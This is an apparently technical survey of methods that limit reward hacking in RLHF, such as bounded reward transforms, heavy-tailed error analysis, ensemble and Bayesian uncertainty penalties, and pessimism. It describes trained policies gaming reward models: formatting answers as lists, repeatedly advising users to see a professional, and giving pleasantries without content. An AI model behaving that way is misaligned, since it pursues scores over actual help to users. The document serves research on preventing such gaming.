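At matched KL, the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. The drop in very high scores is by itself weak evidence of less hacking, since a response can deserve a high score. Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by counting two shortcuts. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and policies trained on the raw harmlessness reward repeatedly told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much rarer under the transformed reward.

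The transform also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another does so 45% and 99% of the time. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, because a high reward on one measure makes up for a low reward on the other. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both measures. With β = 1, using this sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

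The sum of transformed rewards again beat a weighted sum of raw rewards, both in training for both goals and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. Transforming two scores before adding them can change which response best-of-n selects, although transforming a single score does not. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains close to the reference policy mainly to this better way of combining goals. The gains are larger far from the reference policy, and they attribute much of that improvement to reduced reward hacking.

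### A limit on what an error can earn

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the damage from an imperfect reward grows as the reward errors grow and as the KL penalty weakens. A ceiling on the reward limits the damage from overrated responses without identifying them. Because log σ is never positive, the optimal policy satisfies

π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ 1/Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[σ(r − r_ref)^(1/β)].

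Here E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. No response can become more than 1/Z(x) times as common as it was under the reference policy, whatever score it receives.

For example, if the reference policy's responses have win probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/Z(x) = 1 + 1/β, which is 2 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1. It is about 50 at the smallest KL weight in Wang and colleagues' experiments with a single reward, about 0.02. At that weight, a worthless response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 replies could make up at most 0.5% of replies, even if the reward model scored it a million points above everything else. The limit would be the same if every member of an ensemble made that mistake, because the formula doesn't use their disagreement.

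The ceiling protects best against rare responses with extreme errors, and less well against common exploits. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's replies use a format that the reward model always overrates, giving it a 99.9% chance of beating the reference response, while the other replies keep their even spread. The format's share rises to 18% at β = 1 and to about 84% at β = 0.02. A 50-fold limit on the increase keeps a one-in-10,000 error rare, but it doesn't constrain a format that one reply in ten already uses.

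### Concave functions that keep rising

A concave function need not have a ceiling. The logarithm and the square root rise ever more slowly but pass any given value eventually. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a function of this kind, modelled on economists' utility functions. In the version that performed best, a reward r becomes

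log(1 + r) if r > 0, and 2r if r ≤ 0.

Unlike the log-sigmoid, this function makes low rewards count for more than they did originally, because its slope below zero is 2.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on the sum of a raw helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward. A larger Gemma model compared this model's answers with those of a policy trained on the two raw rewards. Excluding ties, it preferred the model trained with the transformed reward in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

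The policy trained on raw rewards visibly hacked them. When a user asked for hot dog toppings besides ketchup and mustard, it replied with pleasantries, a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor. The policy trained on transformed rewards suggested onions and garlic powder.

Removing one part of the function at a time gave less clear results. Replacing the logarithm above zero with a straight line, while keeping the slope of 2 below zero, raised helpfulness from 52% to 60% and lowered harmlessness from 75% to 65%. Keeping the logarithm but reducing the slope below zero to 1 made the policy so evasive that it won only 7% of the decided helpfulness comparisons. The slope below zero mattered much more in these runs than the curve above it, though it is not obvious why a milder penalty for harm should make a model more evasive.

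The threshold of zero was also the same for every prompt, and using a single threshold hurt Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a fixed KL weight of 0.2, so some of the difference between the policies may come from how far each moved from the reference policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A ceiling on the function matters most when reward errors can be very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and ask whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking when a policy is optimised for this sum.

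The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are not. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

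The proof constructs such a policy by making extreme rewards slightly more likely. It raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant, and rescales the other probabilities. Since those rewards all exceed t, this raises the average reward by nearly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(c/(t · P(r > t))), which tends to zero as t grows.

Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives responses above the threshold 1% of the time, which raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gives one such response in 100,000. The average still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the extreme rewards are errors, true quality has hardly changed, since nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this failure *catastrophic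 Goodhart*, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

With a normally distributed reward, the same construction requires a larger KL divergence as t grows, because extreme rewards are so rare that making them more likely adds a lot of divergence.

In the optimal-policy formula, a heavy tail makes Z(x), the average of exp(r/β), infinite. No policy is then optimal, because another always scores higher. We can check whether a transform u avoids this problem by testing whether the average of exp(u(r)/β) is finite. For the reward in the example, the result is different for each of three concave functions.

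| Function of the reward | Ceiling? | Average of exp(u(r)/β) |
|---|---|---|
| √r | No | Infinite at every β |
| log(1 + r) | No | Finite only if β > 1/3 |
| log σ(r − r_ref) | Yes | At most 1 |

Taking the square root of the reward leaves its tail heavy. Taking the logarithm turns the power-law tail into an exponential one, which a large enough KL weight can control, but a weight of 0.2 would be too small here. If the function has an upper bound, any KL weight can control the tail, whatever the distribution of errors. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiments, the helpfulness reward also stayed linear, so there was no limit on how much reward a model could gain by exploiting it.

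The ceiling has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who applies a bounded function such as σ to the policy's average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. This doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the one-in-100,000 policy can bring the bounded value close to its ceiling with almost no KL penalty. If each response's reward is capped at 1, a response that appears once in 100,000 replies adds at most 0.00001 to the average.

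A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the relevant range. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores for text written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found no cause for alarm, since a policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 while incurring about 13 units of KL divergence.

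These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not what goes wrong in ordinary reward training. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β falls. But they think independence fails in practice, and without it, optimization can fail to improve quality even when both tails are light. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, and the reward model makes large, normally distributed errors on responses within one standard deviation of the average and none on the rest. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started. A ceiling therefore protects against extreme errors that researchers have not clearly seen in language reward models, but its value in ordinary training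 depends on reducing the effect of moderate errors.

Best-of-n sampling avoids part of the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, so it cannot become arbitrarily large at negligible KL. This bound does not apply to true quality. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, average quality falls back to the reference level as the threshold rises. An increasing transform of the scores would not help, because the same responses would pass. *Whether or Where?* (2026) presents a diagnostic based on the tail of the scores as an audit before deployment,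 which requires an independent check of true quality.

### Sigmoid rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and trains on σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses. The policy's reward is then the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's response would beat one from the reference policy.

The sigmoid is bounded above and below, and it is not concave everywhere. It is convex below the reference, so a policy that maximises its expected value is risk-averse about responses that score above the reference and risk-seeking about those that score below it. For responses that score 4 and 8 below the reference, the log-sigmoid differs by about 4 and the sigmoid by about 0.02. Using the sigmoid instead of the log-sigmoid would therefore remove most of the policy's incentive to avoid rare but terrible outputs.

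Fu and colleagues worried instead about very large rewards in PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards the policy will receive, and very large rewards make the critic's task harder and the policy's updates erratic. They compared several transforms of the reward on Gemma2-2B, with the KL weight fixed at 0.005. The table gives results after one pass through the training prompts, judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are measured against the model before reward training and adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores are on a 10-point scale.

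| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Raw reward, clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Raw reward, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Training on the raw reward made the model's responses much worse. When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, one model trained this way praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. Clipping the reward also failed, perhaps because the ceiling was tied to the running mean of the rewards and so rose whenever they did.

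With the log-sigmoid, training no longer collapsed, but the reward-model score kept rising while the win rate fell, so reward hacking continued. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, but the KL weight was only about a third of the smallest they used. Near the ceiling, log σ is close to σ − 1, so the two functions treat highly rated responses almost identically, and the ceiling cannot explain why the sigmoid did better. Fu and colleagues placed the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile and the sigmoid's at ordinary reference responses, so the sigmoid flattens at lower scores. The log-sigmoid also has no floor, so the critic may still have to predict a large negative number for a very bad response. Either difference could explain the result, and the comparison does not separate them.

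The rescaled reward helps separate the effect of smaller rewards from the effect of the sigmoid's curve, because at any moment it is a linear function of the original reward. It squeezes all rewards seen so far into the range from 0 to 1, which has much the same effect on the optimal policy as a larger KL weight. It came within four points of the sigmoid, which suggests that much of the benefit came from smaller rewards and less from the curve. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate. The curve mattered more in longer training, where the rescaled reward's win rate declined over a second pass through the data while the sigmoid's held up.

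Even the sigmoid should not prevent hacking indefinitely when the KL weight is this small. Suppose an honest answer beats the reference 90% of the time and an exploit appears to beat it 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.005, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer by exp(0.099/0.005), or about 400 million. Fu and colleagues say their method delays the onset of hacking, which gives developers more time to stop training. They report little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint.

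Good evidence supports flattening high scores in principle. The reward model's estimated win probability tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. A response reaches 0.8 when it scores only 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope at that point, so it flattens rather late.

In a second set of experiments, on Anthropic's helpfulness data, ordinary PPO collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while the sigmoid kept training stable. With Qwen3-4B, training did not collapse with either reward, and the sigmoid made little difference. The sigmoid also had less effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. Llama's win rate under GRPO fell from 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended at 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen did slightly better with the raw reward (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues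 take the weaker effect under GRPO as support for their view that a stable critic explains much of the sigmoid's benefit.

GRPO's normalization is another possible explanation. For each group of responses to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all five responses in a group score between 0.990 and 0.999, the division enlarges those differences to their usual size and undoes much of the flattening.

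Without that division, the opposite problem can arise. *SHIFT* (2026) trains a video generator with a group-based method that subtracts the group's average reward. When the reward was a sigmoid, it saturated, so the differences within each group almost vanished and training stalled. *SHIFT* fixed this by using the raw score and clipping its deviation from the group average.

### What a ceiling gives up

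A ceiling on reward removes the incentive to improve a very good response, even though the improvement is sometimes real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the agent's rewards to a fixed range would make it ignore the rare huge gains and losses that determine whether it makes money. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to the range from −1 to 1.

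*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises high rewards instead of capping them. It trains a policy to raise the probability of exceeding many reward thresholds at once, with more weight on the thresholds that the policy rarely reaches. On tasks such as navigating mazes and optimising code, the resulting policies benefited more from extra attempts than policies trained on average reward. Success on such tasks is measurable, so a rare high reward probably means that the policy has found a better solution, whereas a rare high reward from a reward model fitted to human comparisons is more likely to be an error.

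Accuracy may also matter most at the top of the reward scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a trained policy's performance depends on how accurate the reward is among high-quality responses, and uses explicit scoring rubrics as rewards. If the reward can be made more accurate there, capping it discards useful distinctions between those responses.

Flattening the top of the reward can help even when the reward is exactly right. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives an optimal reward that is a hard threshold, with one high reward for every response above it and one low reward for every response below. Suppose three equally likely responses have true values of 0, 0.9 and 1, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. With β = 1, training on the true values gives an average value of 0.798, while training on rewards of 0, 1 and 1 gives 0.802. Raising the second response's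 reward to 1 shifts probability to it from both of the others. The average rises because the value gained by replacing the worst response outweighs the value lost by replacing the best. Because a hard threshold reacts abruptly to small changes in score, the practical version uses a sigmoid instead.

A ceiling on the reward also leaves an overrated exploit ahead of the honest answer. If the exploit appears to beat the reference 99.9% of the time and the honest answer 90%, the log-sigmoid favours the exploit by a factor of only 1.11 at β = 1, but by about 185 at β = 0.02. Changing β changes the size of this advantage but can't reverse it. To rank the honest answer first, a developer needs evidence that the exploit's score is less trustworthy.

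## How pessimism about a reward model is computed

Training several reward models on the same comparisons can provide some evidence of how reliable a reward estimate is. The comparisons largely determine the scores where data are plentiful, but the scores depend partly on chance where data are scarce, so a wide spread among the models suggests that their average is unreliable. To turn the spread into a lower reward, a developer has to train the models, put their scores on a common scale and combine them into one number.

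### From comparisons to a penalised score

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data. They trained every model on all the data, because training on a subset makes each one less accurate. All five started from the same pretrained language model, so they may well share its errors.

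Bradley-Terry training leaves each model with its own unknown constant for each prompt, and the scores can't be compared until those constants are gone. Suppose five models score a new response and a reference response to the same prompt:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New response | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reference response | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
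| Difference | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |

Model 3 gives the new response its lowest raw score, 2, but that is 4 points above model 3's score for the reference response, the largest margin under any model. Only model 5 scores the new response below the reference, by 2 points. Subtracting each model's score for the reference response shows these differences. It also gives the reference a score of 0 under every model, so the reference appears to have no uncertainty, and the spread of scores for any other response measures uncertainty about its advantage over the reference.

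*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward-model uncertainty, handles the constants during training by adding a penalty proportional to (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))². The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair of scores towards zero in every model. According to *RewardUQ*, practitioners often overlook this step, and without it the constants can inflate the measured spread.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead penalises each response by the standard deviation of its scores, minus the average standard deviation of all the responses seen so far. Subtracting the average keeps the typical penalty near zero, but it shifts every response's reward by the same amount and doesn't remove the differences between the models' constants. Suppose the models agree about one response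 and have a standard deviation of 2 on another. If the constants add an independent variance of 100 to both, the standard deviations become 10 and 10.2. The gap between the two penalties, which is what the policy responds to, falls from 2 to 0.2.

Once the scores are on a common scale, the developer can combine them, and Coste and colleagues tested three rules for doing so. For the differences in the table (3, 2, 4, 3 and −2), the mean μ is 2 and the variance σ² is 4.4.

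| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 2 |
| Minimum | min_k r_k | −2 |
| Mean minus weighted variance | μ − wσ² | −0.2 when w = 0.5 |

Coste and colleagues write λ for the weight, which is w here because λ already stands for the degree of risk aversion in the entropic value. They also divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of models, whereas Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than that number, which gives a variance of 5.5 and a result of −0.75. The difference matters only to a developer who takes w from a theory instead of tuning it.

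The mean is not pessimistic. If model 3 wrongly raised its score from 4 to 54, the mean would rise from 2 to 12, and training would push the policy towards the response. The minimum would stay at −2. As Coste and colleagues note, the minimum protects against overrated responses as long as at least one model doesn't overrate them. It has no weight to tune, but the number of models affects how pessimistic it is. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected minimum is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, so adding models makes the rule more pessimistic even if they disagree no more than before.

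Model 3's overly high score has a stranger effect under the variance rule. It raises the variance to 444, which lowers the penalised reward to −210, far below any model's score. Subtracting one standard deviation instead would still give a very low result, −9.1.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the entropic value of a response's scores,

r̃ = −(1/λ) log[(1/k) Σ exp(−λ r_k)], with λ = 1/β.

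The mean and the minimum are its two limits. To see how quickly it approaches the minimum as λ grows, let m be the lowest score and take exp(−λm) out of the sum:

r̃ = m − (1/λ) log[(1/k) Σ exp(−λ(r_k − m))].

The lowest-scoring model contributes exactly 1 to the sum and the others contribute between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between 1/k and 1. The entropic value is therefore at least the minimum and at most (log k)/λ above it. With five models and λ = 10, the difference is at most 0.16.

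The variance rule is the approximation μ − λσ²/2. It is exact when scores are normally distributed, because the average of exp(−λr) is then exp(−λμ + λ²σ²/2). Since λ = 1/β, the weight on the variance is w = 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues had to choose the weight by trial, and Hahami and colleagues offer 1/(2β) as a default that needs no tuning.

For the five scores above, with σ² = 4.4, the exact and approximate values are:

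| KL weight β | Entropic value | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −20 |

At β = 1 the approximation is slightly too high, because the variance doesn't reflect that most of the disagreement comes from one very low score. At β = 0.1 the approximation is ten times lower than the lowest score.

Tying λ to β makes the policy much more sensitive to variance when β is small. The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r̃/β), which under the normal approximation is exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²)). Halving β therefore doubles the mean term in the exponent but quadruples the variance term. A lower β gives the policy more freedom to leave the reference, which arguably justifies a larger penalty for uncertainty, but the derivation doesn't show that the penalty should grow by exactly this much.

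In practice the default weight is very severe. In their main reinforcement-learning runs, Coste and colleagues used the variance rule with a KL weight of 0.01 and w = 0.5. The default for that KL weight would be w = 50, a hundred times larger. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned weight may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. They may be right, but their preprint is theoretical and they train no policy, so nobody has shown that w = 50 would work even with better variances.

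With only five models, the variance estimates are also rough. If the scores are draws from a normal distribution, an estimated variance of 5.5 has an 80% confidence interval from 2.8 to 20.7. At β = 1, the corresponding interval for the correct penalty is 1.4 to 10.

Hahami and colleagues also trace some of the poor calibration to the labels. Bradley-Terry training uses the same label whether the annotator found a comparison obvious or nearly a toss-up. They recommend recording the annotator's confidence and training with a loss that uses it, or collecting graded labels from an AI judge.

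### Cheaper sources of uncertainty

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the memory of one, and all five must score every response during policy training. A developer with a fixed budget may have to use smaller models, which Zhang and colleagues think is not worthwhile because larger reward models are generally more accurate. Researchers have found several ways to share most of the computation among the ensemble's members.

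*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the language model's large weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a rank-16 correction to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A developer can therefore store one language model and five sets of corrections.

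The members of such an ensemble tend to be too similar, because each learns only a small change to the same model. Zhai and colleagues found that the disagreement in a plain LoRA ensemble rose steeply early in policy training and then barely distinguished good outputs from those of an over-trained policy. To make the members differ more, they stack the A matrices of all the members and train for a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

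With this change, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from the reference. For reward models based on Llama2-7B, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for one fully trained model, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a much smaller model, the three accuracies were almost equal. Two members with perpendicular weights can still give the same wrong score, though.

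A design that needs even less computation is one language model with several output layers, or *heads*. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, attached three linear heads to a shared model and took the minimum of their scores. Each extra head adds only a few thousand weights. Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared model for one pass through the data, compared with three for each member of a full ensemble, and report that the two performed similarly.

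Heads that use the same features share every error in those features. Linear heads may also agree even where the data are uninformative, because with fixed features and a small penalty on the weights, there is a single best solution that all the heads would reach with enough training. *RewardUQ* instead uses 20 small neural networks as heads and penalises each for moving away from its own random starting weights. The data can overcome this penalty where they are informative, and elsewhere the heads keep their random differences.

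A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one head. It computes the reward as θᵀz, where z is the feature vector of the prompt and response and θ is a vector of weights. Before training, it assumes that the weights are normally distributed around zero. After training, it approximates their distribution by another normal distribution, whose spread depends on the matrix

H = Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ + cI,

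where z_w and z_l are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and c sets the strength of the initial assumption. The standard deviation of a response's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). This is small in directions where the compared responses often differed and large where they rarely did. The exact version multiplies each comparison's term by a factor that never exceeds ¼. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factor to save computation, which makes every comparison count for at least four times the information it carries.

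Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula on the last layer of an ordinary reward model, so they need no extra training. They build their matrix M from the features of single responses instead of from differences:

M = Σ (z_w z_wᵀ + z_l z_lᵀ) + cI.

The change matters if the responses in each pair have something in common. Suppose each of 100 comparisons is between a polite answer with a worked example and a polite answer without one. The comparisons carry no information about the value of politeness, because both answers in every pair are polite. With c = 1, the Bayesian formula gives an uncertainty of 0.10 for the worked example and 1 for politeness. The formula with M gives 0.14 and 0.10, so politeness appears to be the better-known feature.

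Zhang and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the error only up to an additive constant. Their better evidence is a simulation in which a 13-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges in labelling the training data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. As policy training went on, the uncertainty computed from the last layer rose along with the gap between the two models' scores. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, and on summaries the disagreement among its models didn't rise steadily. Enlarging the ensemble to five models didn't help.

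*RewardUQ* compared four of these designs: small neural heads, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian linear head, and random *dropout*, which scores a response repeatedly with a random part of the model's last layer switched off each time. The tests used three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the two methods that needed more compute were tested only on models of up to 4 billion. Each method gave every response a confidence interval, and a prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses in a comparison didn't overlap. The main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

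The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the neural heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, while LoRA ensembles and dropout, which adapt the language model, did better starting from a general-purpose model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Since most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, many of them could probably have had better uncertainty estimates with little extra effort.

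These results measure accuracy on a fixed benchmark, and *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training. Training pushes a policy toward responses with unusually high scores, and a method that is well calibrated on ordinary responses can still be overconfident about these high-scoring ones.

### Finding the worst reward for a whole policy

All these measures can feed a penalty on each response. AdvPO, by contrast, trains against the last-layer weights that are worst for the policy's average. Let θ̂ be the fitted last-layer weights and let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The policy's estimated advantage over the references is θ̂ᵀg. The plausible weights θ are those satisfying

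(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b²,

a region around θ̂ that is narrow in well-covered directions and wide elsewhere. The least favourable weights in the region reduce the advantage to

θ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Suppose there are two features, each with a fitted weight of 1, and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the data cover the first feature far better. If the policy raises both features by one unit over the reference, its estimated advantage is 2. With b = 1, the worst-case advantage is 0.995. The least favourable weights are about 0.99 and 0.005, so the policy keeps nearly all of its estimated gain from the first feature and almost none from the second.

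Training then uses those weights, which are updated as the policy changes. A response loses reward to the extent that its features point in the poorly covered direction in which the policy as a whole has drifted. A response whose features point the opposite way gains reward, because it moves the policy's average features back.

In theory, the desired probability that the region contains the true weights determines b. Zhang and colleagues found that probability hard to choose in advance, so they tried four values of b² from 1 to 15. They kept the one that stopped uncertainty from growing late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The tuned region may work well, but its probability of containing the true weights is no longer known.

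### Disagreement among annotators

Even with unlimited data, people may disagree about a fixed response. If half of all annotators would rate a blunt political joke at 2 and the other half at −2, a large enough dataset will lead every reward model in the ensemble to predict an average near 0, so the models will agree even though the annotators still don't. The annotators' disagreement is neither output variability, since the response is fixed, nor reward-model uncertainty, since more comparisons don't reduce it.

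The standard Bradley-Terry model has no place for such a spread. As *RewardUQ* explains, it assumes one fixed reward for each response and attributes all inconsistency between labels to random noise in the choice. A *mean-variance reward model* instead predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each response, with mean r and variance s². The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

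E[σ(r₁ − r₂ + ε)], where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance s₁² + s₂²,

and σ is the logistic function. Greater variance pulls the probability towards 50%.

This makes the variance hard to estimate from a single pair. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, the gap in rewards may be 1 with no spread, or 2 with a combined variance of about 8. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing each response with many others, but in typical data each response appears in only one or two comparisons, so the model has to generalise from similar responses.

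In an ensemble of mean-variance models, the variance of the predicted means across the models reflects reward-model uncertainty, and the average of the predicted variances reflects disagreement among annotators.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) developed this idea in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was or what instructions she followed. They show that ordinary preference learning combines judgements from different hidden contexts much like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Their method predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide distribution can reveal hidden context.

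Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which was which. The test prompts were *jailbreaks*, which are written to get a model to comply with harmful requests. In an invented example, a harmful answer scores 5 with the first group and −3 with the second, while a refusal scores −1 and 1. The harmful answer has a higher mean (1 against 0) but also a higher standard deviation (4 against 1). If the scores are normally distributed, the worst 1% fall below −8.3 for the harmful answer and below −2.3 for the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the reward model favoured the harmful answer less often when answers were ranked by a low quantile such as this than when they were ranked by the mean. They tested only the rankings and did not train a policy on them.

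Penalizing this kind of disagreement has a different justification from penalizing reward-model uncertainty, because the blunt joke's score is already correct. Lowering it gives extra weight to the people who dislike the joke, which is sensible if their dislike reflects harm and less sensible if it reflects taste or politics.

### The Bayesian objection

Pessimism about the reward model faces a more basic challenge from decision theory. Consider a developer who wants the highest expected true reward and has a correct probability distribution over reward functions. For her, only the mean matters:

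E_k E_y[r_k(y)] = E_y[μ(y)].

The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so the developer's objective has no term for the spread of the scores. If one response is worth exactly 1 and another is worth 3, 2, 4, 3 or −2 with equal probability, the second is worth 2 on average. A policy that avoids the second response because its minimum is −2 gives up an average of one point per reply. If the developer thinks a very bad answer does more harm than a very good one does good, she can apply a concave function to the true reward without adding a separate aversion to uncertainty about the reward.

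The optimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues derive averages exp(r/β) over the models, which favours uncertain responses. With β = 1, the five models used alone would multiply the response's reference probability by 20, 7.4, 55, 20 and 0.14 before rescaling. The optimistic formula uses the arithmetic mean of these factors, 20.5. Training on the mean score uses the geometric mean, 7.4, and the pessimistic formula uses the harmonic mean, 0.65.

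Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic formula as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is no concern. But they define optimality by giving each response a probability of being "optimal" that is proportional to exp(r/β). Maximising expected reward is a different criterion, for which the plain mean is correct. The optimistic formula therefore supports the objection less strongly than the linearity argument does, though neither calculation yields pessimism.

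A proper Bayesian mean already takes into account that very high estimates are often errors. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A response with an estimated reward of 3 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 2.4. One with an estimate of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected true reward of only 1, because most of its estimate is probably error. The first response therefore ranks higher by expected true reward, without any aversion to uncertainty. Defenders of pessimism can reply that no developer has a correct distribution from which to compute this mean.

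The plain average of an ensemble does not explicitly make this correction, and training then selects the responses with the highest averages. If the estimates for 1,000 equally good responses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will overstate its response's quality by about 3.2. One effect of a pessimistic rule is to correct a mean that was too high. The correction is crude because it also lowers the estimates of responses that look worse than average, which a proper correction would raise.

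An ensemble's variance can be useful even if its mean is unreliable, because the variance only has to be larger where the mean is more likely to be too high. It doesn't have to match the size of the error. Whether this holds for the responses that training finds is an empirical question. Zhai and colleagues also warn that a penalty may suppress good responses along with bad ones when both are unlike the training data.

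Another reply is that lower bounds carry guarantees that means lack. Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) the estimate, and suppose that the two differ by at most a known margin c(π) for every policy. Let π_best be the policy with the highest true reward. If the developer picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound Ĵ − c, then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − c(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π_best) − c(π_best) ≥ J(π_best) − 2c(π_best).

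The loss is at most twice the margin for the best policy, so it is small whenever the data cover good responses well, even if they contain little information about bad ones. If she instead picks the policy with the highest estimate, π̂, the same steps bound the loss by c(π_best) + c(π̂). The second term is the margin for the chosen policy, whose estimate may be high because the data hardly cover it.

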